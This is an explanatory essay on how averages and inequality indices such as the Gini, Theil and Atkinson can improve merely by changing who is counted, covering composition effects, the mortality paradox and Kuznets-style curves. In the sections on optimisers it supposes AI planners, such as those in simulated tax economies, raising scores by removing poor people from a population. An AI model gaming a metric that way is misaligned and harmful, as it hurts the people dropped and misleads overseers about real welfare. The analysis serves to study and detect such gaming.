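# Gaming per-capita and inequality metrics by changing who is counted

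## What an average or an inequality index is computed from

Per-capita and inequality metrics reduce a long list of incomes, test scores or health outcomes to a single number. Income per head, the poverty rate and the Gini coefficient are the best known. Governments set targets for these metrics, voters and lenders use them to judge governments, and schools and hospitals work to their own averages. Such a number can improve because the people on the list have more or share it more evenly, or because the list itself changes. A poverty rate falls when poor people earn more, but also when they die, emigrate or drop out of the survey. A *composition effect* is the part of a change in an average that comes from changes in who is in the population rather than changes in anyone's situation. *Metric gaming* means improving a figure in ways that don't serve its purpose, and changing the list is one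 way to do it.

### Four choices behind every figure

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 80 have an income of 10,000 a year and 20 have an income of 40,000, in any currency. A statistician has to settle four things before reporting the town's average income or its inequality.

One input is the *reference population*, the set of people the figure covers. It might be everyone who slept in the town on census night, only registered residents, or only taxpayers. Household surveys commonly leave out people in prisons and care homes and people without an address.

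Another is the *unit of analysis*, meaning what counts as one observation: a person, a household, a tax unit, a group or a whole country. Suppose each of the 20 richer people lives with one of the poorer ones, and the statistician assumes that couples share their income equally. The town then has 40 people on 25 and 60 people on 10. Nobody's pay has changed and the mean is still 16, but the Gini coefficient (defined below) drops from 0.30 to 0.225.

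An average or an inequality index also depends on whether it is computed from income before tax, income after tax, consumption or wealth. If the town's 80 poorer people each grow food worth 3, and the statistician starts to count it, the mean rises from 16 to 18.4 and the Gini falls to 0.23.

The last choice is the formula, which reflects a judgement about what matters. Atkinson (1970) pointed out in *On the measurement of inequality* that conventional indices such as the Gini rest on welfare assumptions that their users rarely state. The choice of formula can reverse a ranking of policies. *The AI Economist* (2021) compared tax systems in simulated economies, including the US federal schedule and one based on Emmanuel Saez's optimal-tax theory. The Saez schedule always scored higher than the federal one on a utilitarian measure, which adds up people's utilities with more weight on the poor,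 but the federal schedule often scored higher on a measure that multiplied equality by productivity.

### The indices

Write the incomes as $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, from poorest to richest, where $n$ is the number of people. The mean is the total divided by the number of people:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

In the town, 80 people with incomes of 10 contribute 800 to the total, and 20 people with incomes of 40 contribute another 800. The total is 1,600, so the mean across all 100 people is 16.

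The *headcount ratio* is the share of the population below a poverty line $z$. If $q$ of $n$ people fall below the line, the headcount ratio is $H = q/n$. With a line of 12, $H = 80/100 = 0.80$. The number $q$, here 80, is the *aggregate headcount*.

The *Gini coefficient* is the mean absolute difference between all pairs of incomes, divided by twice the mean income. A value of 0 means that all incomes are equal.

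$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|$$

The town has 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs, including each person paired with themself. In 3,200 of them (2 × 80 × 20), one person is poor and the other rich, and their incomes differ by 30. In the other 6,800, the incomes are equal. The differences add up to 96,000, an average of 9.6 per pair. Dividing this average by 32, twice the mean income, gives a Gini of 0.30.

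An equivalent formula, which the economist Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, uses, works from ranks:

$$G = \frac{n+1}{n} - \frac{2}{n^2\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n+1-i)\,x_i$$

The poorest person's income gets a weight of $n$ and the richest person's a weight of 1. For the town, the weighted sum is 56,800, and the formula again gives 1.01 − 0.71 = 0.30. The rank version shows more clearly than the pairwise version that the weight on a person's income depends on how many people have higher incomes. Changing who is on the list can therefore change the weights of people whose own incomes have stayed the same.

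The *Theil index* compares each income with the mean and weights the logarithm of that ratio by the ratio itself:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{x_i}{\mu}$$

The poorer townspeople have 0.625 times the mean and the richer ones 2.5 times the mean. The two groups contribute −0.235 and 0.458, so $T$ is about 0.223. Analysts like the Theil index because it splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them, which the Gini in general does not.

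The *Atkinson index* has a parameter, $\varepsilon$, for how much a society dislikes inequality:

$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}\right]^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The Atkinson index is the share of total income that a society could give up without loss of welfare if it split the rest evenly. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the index is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. The town's geometric mean is about 13.2, so its index is 0.175. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the harmonic mean replaces the geometric mean, and the same incomes give an index of 0.265.

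A target-setter may want one number for both prosperity and equality. A common choice is mean income times one minus the Gini, $\mu(1-G)$, which for the town is 16 × 0.70 = 11.2. This is the average of the lower income when two people are drawn at random and the same person can be drawn twice. In 96 per cent of draws at least one is poor, so the lower income is 10. In the other 4 per cent it is 40, which gives an average of 11.2.

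### Anonymity and replication invariance

Every index above has two properties that economists usually treat as basic good manners in a statistic. *Anonymity*, or symmetry, means that names do not matter: if two people swap incomes, the figure stays the same. *Replication invariance* means that the figure stays the same when someone copies the whole population a whole number of times. In symbols, with $W$ for the index,

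$$W(x, x, \dots, x) = W(x)$$

Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, stated the replication property for inequality measures, calling it "proportionate additions to persons". He defined inequality as the welfare a society could reach if incomes were equal, divided by the welfare it actually reaches. Doubling the number of people at every income level doubles both, so the ratio stays the same.

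Anonymity is useful because it rules out measures that give some people extra weight because of who they are. Replication invariance lets a statistician compare Iceland with India, or use a sample of a few thousand to represent a nation. It also covers changes in population size, which Dalton's better-known principle of transfers does not. Dalton's principle holds that moving income from a richer to a poorer person reduces inequality, but it applies only when the number of people and their total income are constant. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, describes replication invariance as the usual way to extend comparisons at a fixed population size to comparisons across different sizes.

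Together, anonymity and replication invariance imply that the index depends only on the share of people at each income level. Suppose one list has $n$ people, another has $m$, and both have the same share of people at each income level. Making $m$ copies of the first list and $n$ copies of the second gives two lists of $nm$ entries that match except perhaps in order. By anonymity, these long lists have the same index value. By replication invariance, each has the same value as the list it came from, so the original lists also have the same value.

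A hamlet of five people, four on 10 and one on 40, shows what drops out.

| Figure | Town of 100 | Hamlet of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 16 | 16 |
| Headcount ratio (line at 12) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Theil index | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Atkinson index ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Aggregate headcount | 80 | 4 |
| Total income | 1,600 | 80 |

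If the hamlet were all that remained of the town after a disaster, the first six rows would record no event at all. Only the last two, which are totals, would register the loss, and the aggregate headcount would register it as 76 fewer poor people. (Some software divides by $n(n-1)$ instead of $n^2$ when it computes the Gini. That version is not replication invariant: it gives 0.303 for the town and 0.375 for the hamlet.)

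Anonymity also removes the link between a person on last year's list and the same person on this year's. Subramanian's 2012 paper notes that anonymity therefore justifies treating one distribution as another with people added or taken away. A town's figures can be identical whether 20 poor residents prospered or 20 poor residents left and 20 prosperous strangers moved in.

Few economists object to either property, though some have challenged replication invariance. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, compares the headcount ratio, which is replication invariant, with the aggregate headcount, which is not, and argues that each is an extreme position. Combining replication invariance with other requirements that seem reasonable can produce a contradiction.

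### Optimising over a list that can change

An *optimiser* is any person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions to improve a stated figure. In the textbook problem, it maximises $W(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ through actions that change people's incomes but not who is counted. The notation often builds in this restriction. For example, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards to train software to serve several users fairly. It scores outcomes with a generalised Gini welfare function, a weighted sum of the users' ordered utilities that is related to $\mu(1-G)$. The function takes a list of exactly $D$ numbers, so the length of the list is fixed before training begins.

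Researchers have built automated tax-setters that follow the same pattern. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the simulated economies described above, trained an AI planner to raise the product of productivity and equality, with equality defined as one minus the Gini. Compared with a free market, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. *LLM Economist* (2025) defines social welfare as an average over $N$ simulated agents. In *TaxAI* (2023), one version of the government receives a reward equal to minus the Gini of income times the Gini of wealth. That reward is highest when everyone has the same income, however low, and it has no term for the number of households. These omissions do little harm while the planner can only set taxes, since taxes change incomes but not who is counted.

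Outside such models, many optimisers have other instruments. Let $a$ be an action and $N(a)$ the set of people in the reference population once the optimiser has taken it, with $n(a)$ members. The problem is then

$$\max_a \; W\big(x_1(a), \dots, x_{n(a)}(a)\big)$$

The action now affects $W$ through people's incomes, through who belongs to $N(a)$, and through how many belong. $W$ is the same function as before, and one cannot tell from its value which of these changes produced an improvement. A drastic way to change the membership would be to strike all 80 poor people off the town's list, which would raise the mean to 40 and cut the Gini to zero.

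Someone who does have names can separate the channels, at least for the mean. Call the people who are on the list both before and after the *stayers*, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu'_S$ be their mean income before and after. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the published means, then

$$\mu' - \mu = (\mu'_S - \mu_S) + (\mu_S - \mu) + (\mu' - \mu'_S)$$

The first bracket is the change in the stayers' own incomes. The other two, which come from leavers and entrants, make up the composition effect. Suppose ten of the town's poorer residents move away, ten people with incomes of 40 move in, and nobody else's income changes. Mean income rises from 16 to 19. Leavers account for 0.67 of the rise and entrants for 2.33, while stayers contribute nothing.

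Many surveys interview different people each year, so analysts cannot identify the people who stayed and have to compare groups instead. A technical note, *Inequality measures and their decompositions*, gives a method for doing this with an index closely related to the Theil index. The method divides a change in inequality into parts due to shifts in the groups' sizes, shifts in their relative incomes and changes in inequality within each group. It can detect a fall in the number of farm labourers, for example, but not the replacement of poor farm labourers by less poor ones.

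### Gaming, side effects and honest redefinition

A composition effect is an arithmetical fact and is not evidence of motive. The town's poverty rate could fall to the same published figure for three different reasons. The council might have paid poor families to move away the month before the census, which is deliberate gaming. It might have demolished unsafe flats whose tenants then found homes in the next town, which lowers the rate as a side effect. Or the statistics office might have decided, after years of complaints from farmers, to count home-grown food as income, which is an honest change of definition.

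An action is gaming rather than a side effect if the optimiser would have acted differently had the action not affected the figure. Nobody can observe this directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on it. Building safety does not easily explain departures that bunch just before the count and reverse just after it. The safety explanation is also weaker if the council cleared the flats with the poorest tenants and left equally unsafe flats standing. Investigators can compare the town with similar towns that have no poverty target, or look for internal documents that discuss the effect on the rate. None of this evidence is conclusive alone, and departures can bunch for innocent reasons, such as the end of a budget year. An AI system may leave no such documents, but its developer can run an experiment that is impossible with a town council. The developer can rerun the system with the figure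 computed over a *roster*, a list of people fixed before the optimiser acts, and check whether the suspicious action disappears.

The distinction can also become less clear over time. A council that learns that its demolitions make the poverty rate look better, and then campaigns on the lower rate, is misleading voters, even though it did not game the figure by demolishing the flats.

When a redefinition is honest, the office announces it before knowing the new results, gives a reason that would hold whichever way the figure moved, and recomputes earlier years on the new definition. In the town, counting home-grown food lowers the Gini from 0.30 to 0.23. If the families grew just as much food last year, last year's Gini on the new definition is also 0.23, and the apparent improvement disappears. Because officials can adopt a sound definition at a suspiciously convenient time, the recomputed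 series is more useful than any evidence about their motives. It lets a reader remove the effect of the change without guessing why they made it.

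## How removing people changes the mean and the Gini coefficient

If the town's 80 poorer residents leave one at a time, each departure raises the mean, but the Gini coefficient rises for the first 40 departures and then falls. The formulas give the same result whether people die, move away or drop out of a register, so "removal" covers all of these.

### The rule for the mean

When a person with income $x$ leaves a population of $n$ people, the other $n-1$ people share a total of $n\mu - x$. The new mean is

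$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu - x}{n-1} = \mu + \frac{\mu - x}{n-1}$$

The mean therefore rises whenever someone with a below-mean income leaves. In the town, the mean rises by 6/99, or about 0.06, when one poor person leaves, and falls by 24/99, or about 0.24, when one rich person leaves. A newcomer with income $x$ changes the mean by $(x-\mu)/(n+1)$.

If the leavers make up a share $s$ of the population and have a mean income of $m$, the change is

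$$\mu' - \mu = \frac{s}{1-s}\,(\mu - m)$$

The fraction $s/(1-s)$ grows faster than $s$ because each removal leaves fewer people to average over. Removing the first 40 poor people adds 4 to the town's mean, and removing the other 40 adds another 20.

Removing anyone whose income is below the mean raises the mean. Incomes are usually skewed, so more than half of a population can be below the mean without being poor. As the mean rises, people who were above it can fall below it. An optimiser that had to raise the mean and could remove anyone would continue until only the people with the highest income were left.

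### The Gini with two incomes

Suppose a share $p$ of the population has income $a$ and everyone else has a higher income $b$. Two people drawn at random have different incomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the difference is then $b-a$. Dividing the average difference by twice the mean gives

$$G = \frac{p(1-p)(b-a)}{\mu}, \qquad \mu = pa + (1-p)b$$

For the town this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 30 / 16 = 0.30, as before. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $b(1-p)^2 = ap^2$, so the Gini peaks at

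$$p^* = \frac{\sqrt{b}}{\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}}$$

Removing poor people lowers the Gini only once their share of the population is below $p^*$. If poor people have an income of $a = 10$ and rich people have an income of $b = 40$, $p^*$ is two thirds. At that share, the mean is $\sqrt{ab} = 20$ and the Gini is $(\sqrt{b}-\sqrt{a})/(\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{a})$, or one third.

The early rise happens because most pairs in the town consist of two poor people with the same income. Removing poor people mainly removes these pairs, so the average difference grows from 9.6 to 13.3 by the time 40 have gone. The mean also grows, which holds the ratio down, but it grows more slowly than the average difference.

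| Poor people removed | Share poor | Mean | Gini | Mean × (1 − Gini) | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.300 | 11.2 | 1,120 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.333 | 13.3 | 800 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.300 | 17.5 | 700 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 800 |

Any two different values of $p$ that produce the same Gini $g$ add up to $1+g$. The town starts at $p = 0.8$ with a Gini of 0.30, so its Gini returns to 0.30 at $p = 1.3 - 0.8 = 0.5$, which it reaches after 60 departures.

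### Small steps and longer plans

Whether an optimiser removes poor people to lower the Gini can depend on how far ahead it searches. Suppose it can remove only poor people and tries one removal at a time. The first removal would raise the Gini from 0.3000 to 0.3011, so it stops. An optimiser that looks further ahead finds that the 61st removal brings the Gini below its starting value and the 80th brings it to zero. If it can remove only 50 people, however, it also removes no one.

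This protection depends on the poor being a large majority. If the town had started with 60 poor people and 40 rich ones, every removal of a poor person would have lowered the Gini. A wider income gap weakens the protection further. When the rich earn twice as much as the poor, removing poor people lowers the Gini once their share of the population is below 0.59. When the rich earn a hundred times as much, that threshold rises to 0.91.

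An optimiser that may remove anybody from the original town can lower the Gini more easily by removing the rich. Removing one rich person lowers it to 0.295. Removing all 20 lowers it to zero, with a quarter as many removals as it would take to remove all the poor, but the mean falls to 10 and the poverty rate rises from 80 to 100 per cent. A town council with a Gini target and a rule that mean income must not fall would have to remove poor people instead, and at least 61 of them before the Gini fell below its original value.

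### Many different incomes

Real populations have more than two incomes, and there the rule depends on how far a person is from everyone else. Let $y$ be the income of the person who leaves and $d$ the average distance between $y$ and all incomes in the population. The departure takes $2nd$ out of the sum of pairwise differences and $y$ out of total income. Comparing the new Gini with the old one shows that it rises exactly when

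$$d < G\left(\mu + \frac{n-1}{n}\,y\right)$$

Removing a poor resident of the town raises the Gini, because $d = 6$ is less than the right-hand side, 7.77. Removing a rich resident lowers it, because $d = 24$ is greater than 16.68.

The average distance $d$ can never be smaller than the distance between $y$ and the mean. It follows that removal always lowers the Gini for anyone with

$$y < \mu\,\frac{1-G}{1+G} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y > \mu\,\frac{1+G}{1-G}$$

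In a population with a Gini of 0.40, these limits are 43 per cent of the mean and 2.33 times the mean. Removing a person outside them lowers the Gini immediately, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, while removing people near the middle raises it. In the town, the lower limit is 8.6 and the poor earn 10, just above it, so removing them raises the Gini before lowering it. In a population with a thin tail of very poor people, a small-step optimiser would lower the Gini from the first removal.

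Removing the richest people always lowers the mean, but it lowers the Gini only if they are sufficiently richer than everyone else. In a town with 20 poor and 20 rich people, for example, removing one rich person raises the Gini.

### People with no income

For people with an income of zero there is no turning point. Let $s$ be their share of the population and $G'$ the Gini among everyone else. Pairs of people who both have an income contribute $(1-s)G'$ to the overall Gini, and pairs in which one person has nothing contribute $s$. So $G = s + (1-s)G'$, and removing the people without income gives

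$$G' = \frac{G-s}{1-s}$$

If 5 per cent of a population have no income and the Gini coefficient is 0.40, leaving them out lowers the Gini to 0.368 and raises mean income by 5.3 per cent, although total income is unchanged.

The World Bank's *Gini Coefficient (No Zero Income)*, a series for Latin America and the Caribbean, leaves out every observation with an income of zero. This can be reasonable, since a zero in a survey may stand for a missing answer, and the exclusion is stated in the series' name. But leaving out zeros lowers the Gini, so a country in this series will look more equal than it should when compared with a country whose Gini includes them.

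The choice of software can also affect who is counted. Jenkins wrote *INEQDEC0*, a program for the statistics package Stata, because its parent program includes indices that Jenkins treats as undefined for zero or negative incomes. To accept such incomes, Jenkins had to limit the new program to four measures, including the Gini. An analyst who wants one of the other indices has to drop the people with no income or assign them a positive one.

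When one person has all the income, the Gini is $(n-1)/n$, so adding a third person with no income raises it from 0.50 to 0.67. Subramanian considers a rule under which this addition would not change measured inequality, because it was already as high as it could be for that number of people. The software variant of the Gini that divides by $n(n-1)$ satisfies the rule but is not replication invariant, meaning that duplicating everyone in the population can change its value.

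### How the Theil and Atkinson indices respond

With two incomes, the Theil and Atkinson indices also rise and then fall as the poor leave, but they peak at different points. The Theil index peaks when the mean reaches $ab\ln(b/a)/(b-a)$, which in the town is 18.5. The Atkinson index with $\varepsilon = 1$ peaks when the mean reaches $(b-a)/\ln(b/a)$, or 21.6. With $\varepsilon = 2$, it peaks when half the population is poor, whatever the two incomes are. Half the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by twice the squared mean), one of the measures in Jenkins's program, peaks when the poor share is $b/(a+b)$, which in the town is the starting share of 0.80.

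| Index | Share poor at the peak | Removals needed to get below the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared coefficient of variation | 0.80 | 1 |
| Theil | 0.72 | 48 |
| Gini | 0.67 | 61 |
| Atkinson ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 0.61 | 68 |
| Atkinson ($\varepsilon = 2$) | 0.50 | 76 |

The lower rows show indices that put more weight on the bottom of the distribution. These protect the poor best against partial removal, but not against removal of the whole group. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the Atkinson index approaches one minus the ratio of the lowest income to the mean. In this limit, the town's index starts at 0.375 and rises with each poor person removed, reaching 0.741 when only one remains. Removing that person too drops it to zero, so an optimiser that can remove everyone in the group has as much to gain from this index as from any other.

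People with no income have an even larger effect. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, one resident with zero income raises the Atkinson index to its maximum of 1. If such a person joined the town, the index with $\varepsilon = 1$ would rise from 0.175 to 1, and removing that person from the data would return it to 0.175. The Theil index changes less if zero incomes are treated as contributing nothing to the sum. Removing a share $s$ of the population with no income then changes the index by $\ln(1-s)$, a fall of 0.051 when $s$ is 5 per cent.

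### Whether a combined score protects anyone

A combined score might seem safer, since an optimiser then has to look after income and equality together. With mean income times one minus the Gini, which economists call Sen's welfare index, the opposite is true. For two incomes the score is

$$\mu(1-G) = a + (1-p)^2(b-a)$$

This score rises every time $p$ falls. In the town it goes from 11.2 to 13.3, 17.5 and finally 40, so even an optimiser that takes one step at a time is rewarded for removing the poor from the first step. The Gini still rises at first, but the gain in the mean outweighs it. Removing the 20 rich people instead lowers the score from 11.2 to 10.

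If total income replaces the mean, removing all the poor lowers the score instead of raising it. Total income times (1 − Gini) is 1,120 for the full town and 800 once the poor have left, because losing the 80 poor people's combined income of 800 outweighs the gain from perfect equality. The score is also 800 if all the rich leave instead.

If the poor earn 1 instead of 10, however, total income is 880, the Gini is 0.709 and the score is 256. Removing all 80 of them raises it to 800. In general, removing the whole poor group raises the total-based score when

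$$a < (1-p)(b-a)$$

The left side is what each poor person adds to the total, and the right side is how much each one lowers the score through inequality. If 80 per cent of people are poor and each rich person has an income of 40, the break-even income for a poor person is 6.67. Removing the poor as a group raises the score only if each has an income below that.

In cases between the safe and the unsafe ones, only an optimiser that plans ahead would remove people. If each poor person earns 5, the score is 640. Removing one of them lowers it to 636, but removing all 80 raises it to 800. If each earns less than about 1.55, removing just one raises the score.

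If the score is total income, an optimiser has no reason to remove anyone who earns something, and removing people who earn nothing makes no difference. If the score is total income multiplied by $1-G$, removing people who earn nothing always raises it. Removing a share $s$ of the population with no income leaves the total unchanged and raises $1-G$ by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. Including total income in the score therefore protects people in proportion to what they earn, and the poorest are the first to lose that protection. The AI planner's goal in the simulated economies described earlier, the product of productivity and equality, is a score of this kind.

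### The same curve in the economics of development

Economists have known about this rise and fall since the 1950s from studying how inequality changes when people move from poor farms to richer cities. Anonymity and replication invariance make the two problems nearly identical, because the indices depend only on the share of people at each income. Suppose 30 of the town's poor find better work and earn 40. The town then has 50 poor and 50 rich people, a mean of 25 and a Gini of 0.30. Removing 60 poor people instead would give the same mean and Gini, but total income would be 1,000 rather than 2,500.

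Kuznets (1955) worked through a numerical example with two sectors, agriculture and everything else, in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*. He held incomes within each sector fixed and let agriculture's share of the population fall from 0.8 to 0.2. To measure inequality, he subtracted the income share of the poorest fifth from that of the richest fifth. With moderate inequality inside both sectors and incomes outside agriculture twice as high, this gap rose from 23.7 percentage points to a peak of 26.1 at an agricultural share of 0.6, then fell to 20.2. When incomes outside agriculture were four times as high, the peak came at a share of 0.7. The two-income formula for the Gini puts the turning points at 0.59 and 0.67, close to Kuznets's results even though he used another measure and allowed for inequality within the sectors.

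Later work turned the example into theorems. Kanbur (2017), in *Structural Transformation and Income Distribution*, explains the intuition. Inequality between two groups is zero when everybody belongs to either one, so it must rise and then fall as people move from one group to the other. Kanbur credits Sherman Robinson with an early demonstration in 1976, for the variance of the logarithm of income. Anand and Kanbur (1993), in *The Kuznets Process and the Inequality-Development Relationship*, derived the curve and the conditions for a turning point for six inequality indices, then fitted each curve to data from 60 countries.

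Their estimated turning points differed widely from index to index. Savvides (1999), in *On the Turning Point in the Inequality-Development Relationship*, re-estimated the six equations jointly and found most of the differences too small to distinguish from chance. That dispute is about noisy comparisons between countries, so it doesn't affect the differences calculated for the town, which are exact.

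The Lorenz curve shows the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on, and multiplying it by mean income gives the generalised Lorenz curve. Kakwani's *Income Inequality, Welfare and Poverty in a Developing Economy* proves that if the rich sector's generalised curve lies above the poor sector's throughout, the curve for the whole country rises at every point as the poor sector's share of the population shrinks, whatever the spread of incomes within each sector. The combined score, mean income times one minus the Gini, is twice the area under that curve, so it rises too. Kakwani interprets this as an increase in welfare, which is reasonable when people move to better-paid work, but the theorem also holds when people in the poor sector are removed from the population.

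Inequality inside the groups can remove the turning point. Kanbur shows this with the mean log deviation, the average of the logarithm of mean income divided by each person's income, which ranks distributions in the same way as the Atkinson index with $\varepsilon = 1$. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be its values within the rich and poor groups, and $k$ the ratio of the groups' mean incomes. Overall inequality eventually falls only if

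$$L_1 - L_2 < \frac{1}{k} - 1 + \ln k$$

For a ratio of 4, the right-hand side is 0.64. If inequality among the rich exceeds inequality among the poor by more than 0.64, every removal from the poor group raises the index, including the last.

Gary Fields objected to the inverted U itself. His *A Welfare Economic Approach to Growth and Distribution in the Dual Economy* (1979) examined how to judge growth of this kind, and in later papers he proposed a measure that first falls and then rises. Burger explains the idea in the encyclopedia entry *Fields' Index of Economic Inequality*. When a society of six goes from one rich member to two, the rich person's position becomes less exclusive, and Fields thought this should count for more than the growing isolation of the remaining poor. Burger replies that the incomes change from (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4) to (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4), so each of the four people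 still poor drops from a ninth of all income to a twelfth, and it is reasonable for measured inequality to rise.

Two further results count against Fields. Figini (1999), in *On the Properties of the Fields' Index of Inequality*, argues that his index is inconsistent with the Lorenz curve, and Burger (2001), in *U or Inverted-U?*, found that the Atkinson index could produce Fields's pattern only with bizarre assumptions about aversion to inequality. Still, Fields's intuition captures a difference that the standard indices miss. A second rich person makes the first less exclusive, whereas removing a poor person adds nobody to the rich and leaves the other poor people more isolated, so removal looks worse than growth on both of his criteria.

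*Is That Really a Kuznets Curve?* (Ravallion and Chen, 2021) estimates how large the effect is in practice, using China, where inequality rose after the early 1980s and turned down around 2008. The paper starts from inequality in 1981 and simulates what the growth of the urban population alone would have done. Simulated inequality is almost flat until the late 1990s and then declines slightly. The urban share grew by only about 1.1 percentage points a year, and two effects of urbanisation nearly cancelled out: in 2000, the income gap between city and countryside pushed inequality up, while lower inequality within cities pushed it down. Ravallion and Chen find it more plausible that changes in the urban-rural income gap, due partly to farm policy reforms, caused the turning points.

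## When deaths among the poor lower measured poverty

Across the world, poor people die younger on average than rich people, and their deaths lower measured poverty by removing them from the population. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) write in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*: "If a poor person dies, poverty decreases." Later economists call this the *mortality paradox*. In the abstract of the journal version, published under the same title, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007) specify a death "because of poverty". The arithmetic is the same for any cause of death, but it is most disturbing when poverty itself causes the deaths that lower the poverty rate.

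In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people aged 60, 200 are poor. Fifteen years later, half of the poor and 80 per cent of the others are still alive, and nobody's income has changed. That leaves 100 poor people and 640 others, so the headcount ratio has fallen from 20 per cent to 13.5 per cent. It fell because the poor died at a higher rate, and would still be 20 per cent if both groups had died at the same rate.

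The economist Amartya Sen had already objected in 1976 that the headcount ratio stays the same when poor people become poorer. His objection led to measures that take account of how poor people are, of which the most widely used are the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke or FGT measures:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i<z}\left(\frac{z-x_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the measure is the headcount ratio. With $\alpha = 1$, each poor person counts in proportion to how far they are below the poverty line $z$, and with $\alpha = 2$, the poorest get still more weight.

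Kanbur and Mukherjee's claim that the paradox also affects these measures is only partly true. A death lowers $P_\alpha$ only if the dead person's term in the sum exceeds the average over the whole population, in which non-poor people count as zero. Someone just below the line has a term close to zero when $\alpha$ is 1 or 2, so their death raises the measure slightly, while the death of a very poor person lowers it. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, also conclude that these measures can move either way when poor people's survival worsens.

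### Giving the dead an income

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose keeping the dead in the reference population. They choose a normative lifespan $L$ of about 80 years and include everyone born within the last $L$ years, alive or dead. Each person who died early gets an imputed income for the years between their death and age $L$.

They first work this out for a simple society in which incomes never change. Each income level $x_i$ has one living person, who dies after $l_i$ years and is replaced by a newborn. The repaired measure is

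$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x_i<z} I(L/l_i)\left(\frac{z-x_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad N = \sum_i I(L/l_i)$$

where $I$ rounds up to a whole number. Suppose one person in five is poor, the poor live for 40 years and everyone else lives for 80. The ordinary headcount ratio is 20 per cent. The repaired one counts two poor people, one of them dead, and four others, which gives 33 per cent. The rounding makes this version crude, since a life of 79 years has the same weight as one of 40. The choice of $L$ also matters, and Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that changing it from 80 to 70 could change which of two populations looks poorer.

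The harder choice is the imputed income. For the 1,000 people above, of whom 100 poor and 160 non-poor have died, the options give very different poverty rates:

| Income imputed to the dead | Dead people who count as poor | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (survivors only) | – | 13.5% |
| Each person's last income | 100 | 20% |
| One value below the line for everyone | 260 | 36% |
| One value above the line for everyone | 0 | 10% |

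Kanbur and Mukherjee don't fix the exact income to assign to a dead person, but they require it to be positive and no higher than the person's income when alive. People who were never poor must also not become poor by dying. Assigning the person's last income makes the measure neutral about death, while a lower value adds a penalty, on the assumption that people are better off alive. The headcount ratio is unaffected by this penalty, because a poor person is below the line either way, but the FGT measures with a positive $\alpha$ do reflect it. In a footnote, they set aside the idea that death might relieve a poor person's suffering, which would call for a higher value.

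Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2011), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, object that these limits allow too many answers. They propose imputing a specific figure, the *welfare-neutral income*, at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. Suppose an epidemic kills people who would have lived on 5,000 euros a year and would have much preferred that to death. If a statistician imputes 5,000 euros to each of them, measured poverty is the same as if the epidemic had never happened, although its victims lost something they valued. Imputing the welfare-neutral income instead treats death as equivalent only to a life that the person would have valued no more than death.

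In practice this income is tiny. The authors estimate it at 284 euros a year for Belgium, where the poverty line is 10,236 euros. Everyone who dies early therefore counts as poor, including the rich, which breaks one of Kanbur and Mukherjee's limits. One defence is that an early death is itself a severe deprivation, but the result no longer measures low income, and comparing it with an ordinary poverty rate is misleading. The estimate also depends on a country's average income, and in the 2016 paper it ranges from 53 euros in Poland to 626 in Norway. For the headcount ratio, at least, the exact figure makes no difference as long as it is below the poverty line.

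### When the repaired measure stops responding to mortality

Divide the original population into groups by income, and let $\pi_j$ be the share of group $j$ that survives. Let $S_j$ be average poverty among the group's survivors, measured by the FGT terms above, and $D_j$ average poverty among its dead, calculated from their imputed incomes. A group of $n_j$ people then contributes

$$n_j\left[\pi_j S_j + (1-\pi_j)D_j\right]$$

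to total poverty, which the statistician divides by the size of the original population. The contribution is independent of $\pi_j$ only if $D_j = S_j$. So the repaired measure ignores mortality when, in every group, the dead have the same average poverty as the survivors. Lefèbvre and colleagues derive this condition for the FGT measures.

Imputing the last income meets the condition if incomes do not change with age. If they do change, the statistician has to assume that the dead would have fared as survivors did, so that if half of the poor 60-year-olds who survive to 75 have escaped poverty, half of the dead would have too. If the poorest or sickest members of each group die first, the imputed incomes will be too high.

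A measure that meets the condition no longer improves when poor people die, but it doesn't get worse either, so an optimiser judged on it has no reason to prevent their deaths. Analysts who want early death to count as a harm have to give up invariance and impute to the dead less than the survivors have. I expect the neutral version to suit comparisons of living standards, and the version with a penalty to suit an overall judgement of how a society treats its poor.

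### The missing poor in Europe

The evidence so far concerns side effects. None of the studies looks for officials who let poor people die to improve a figure.

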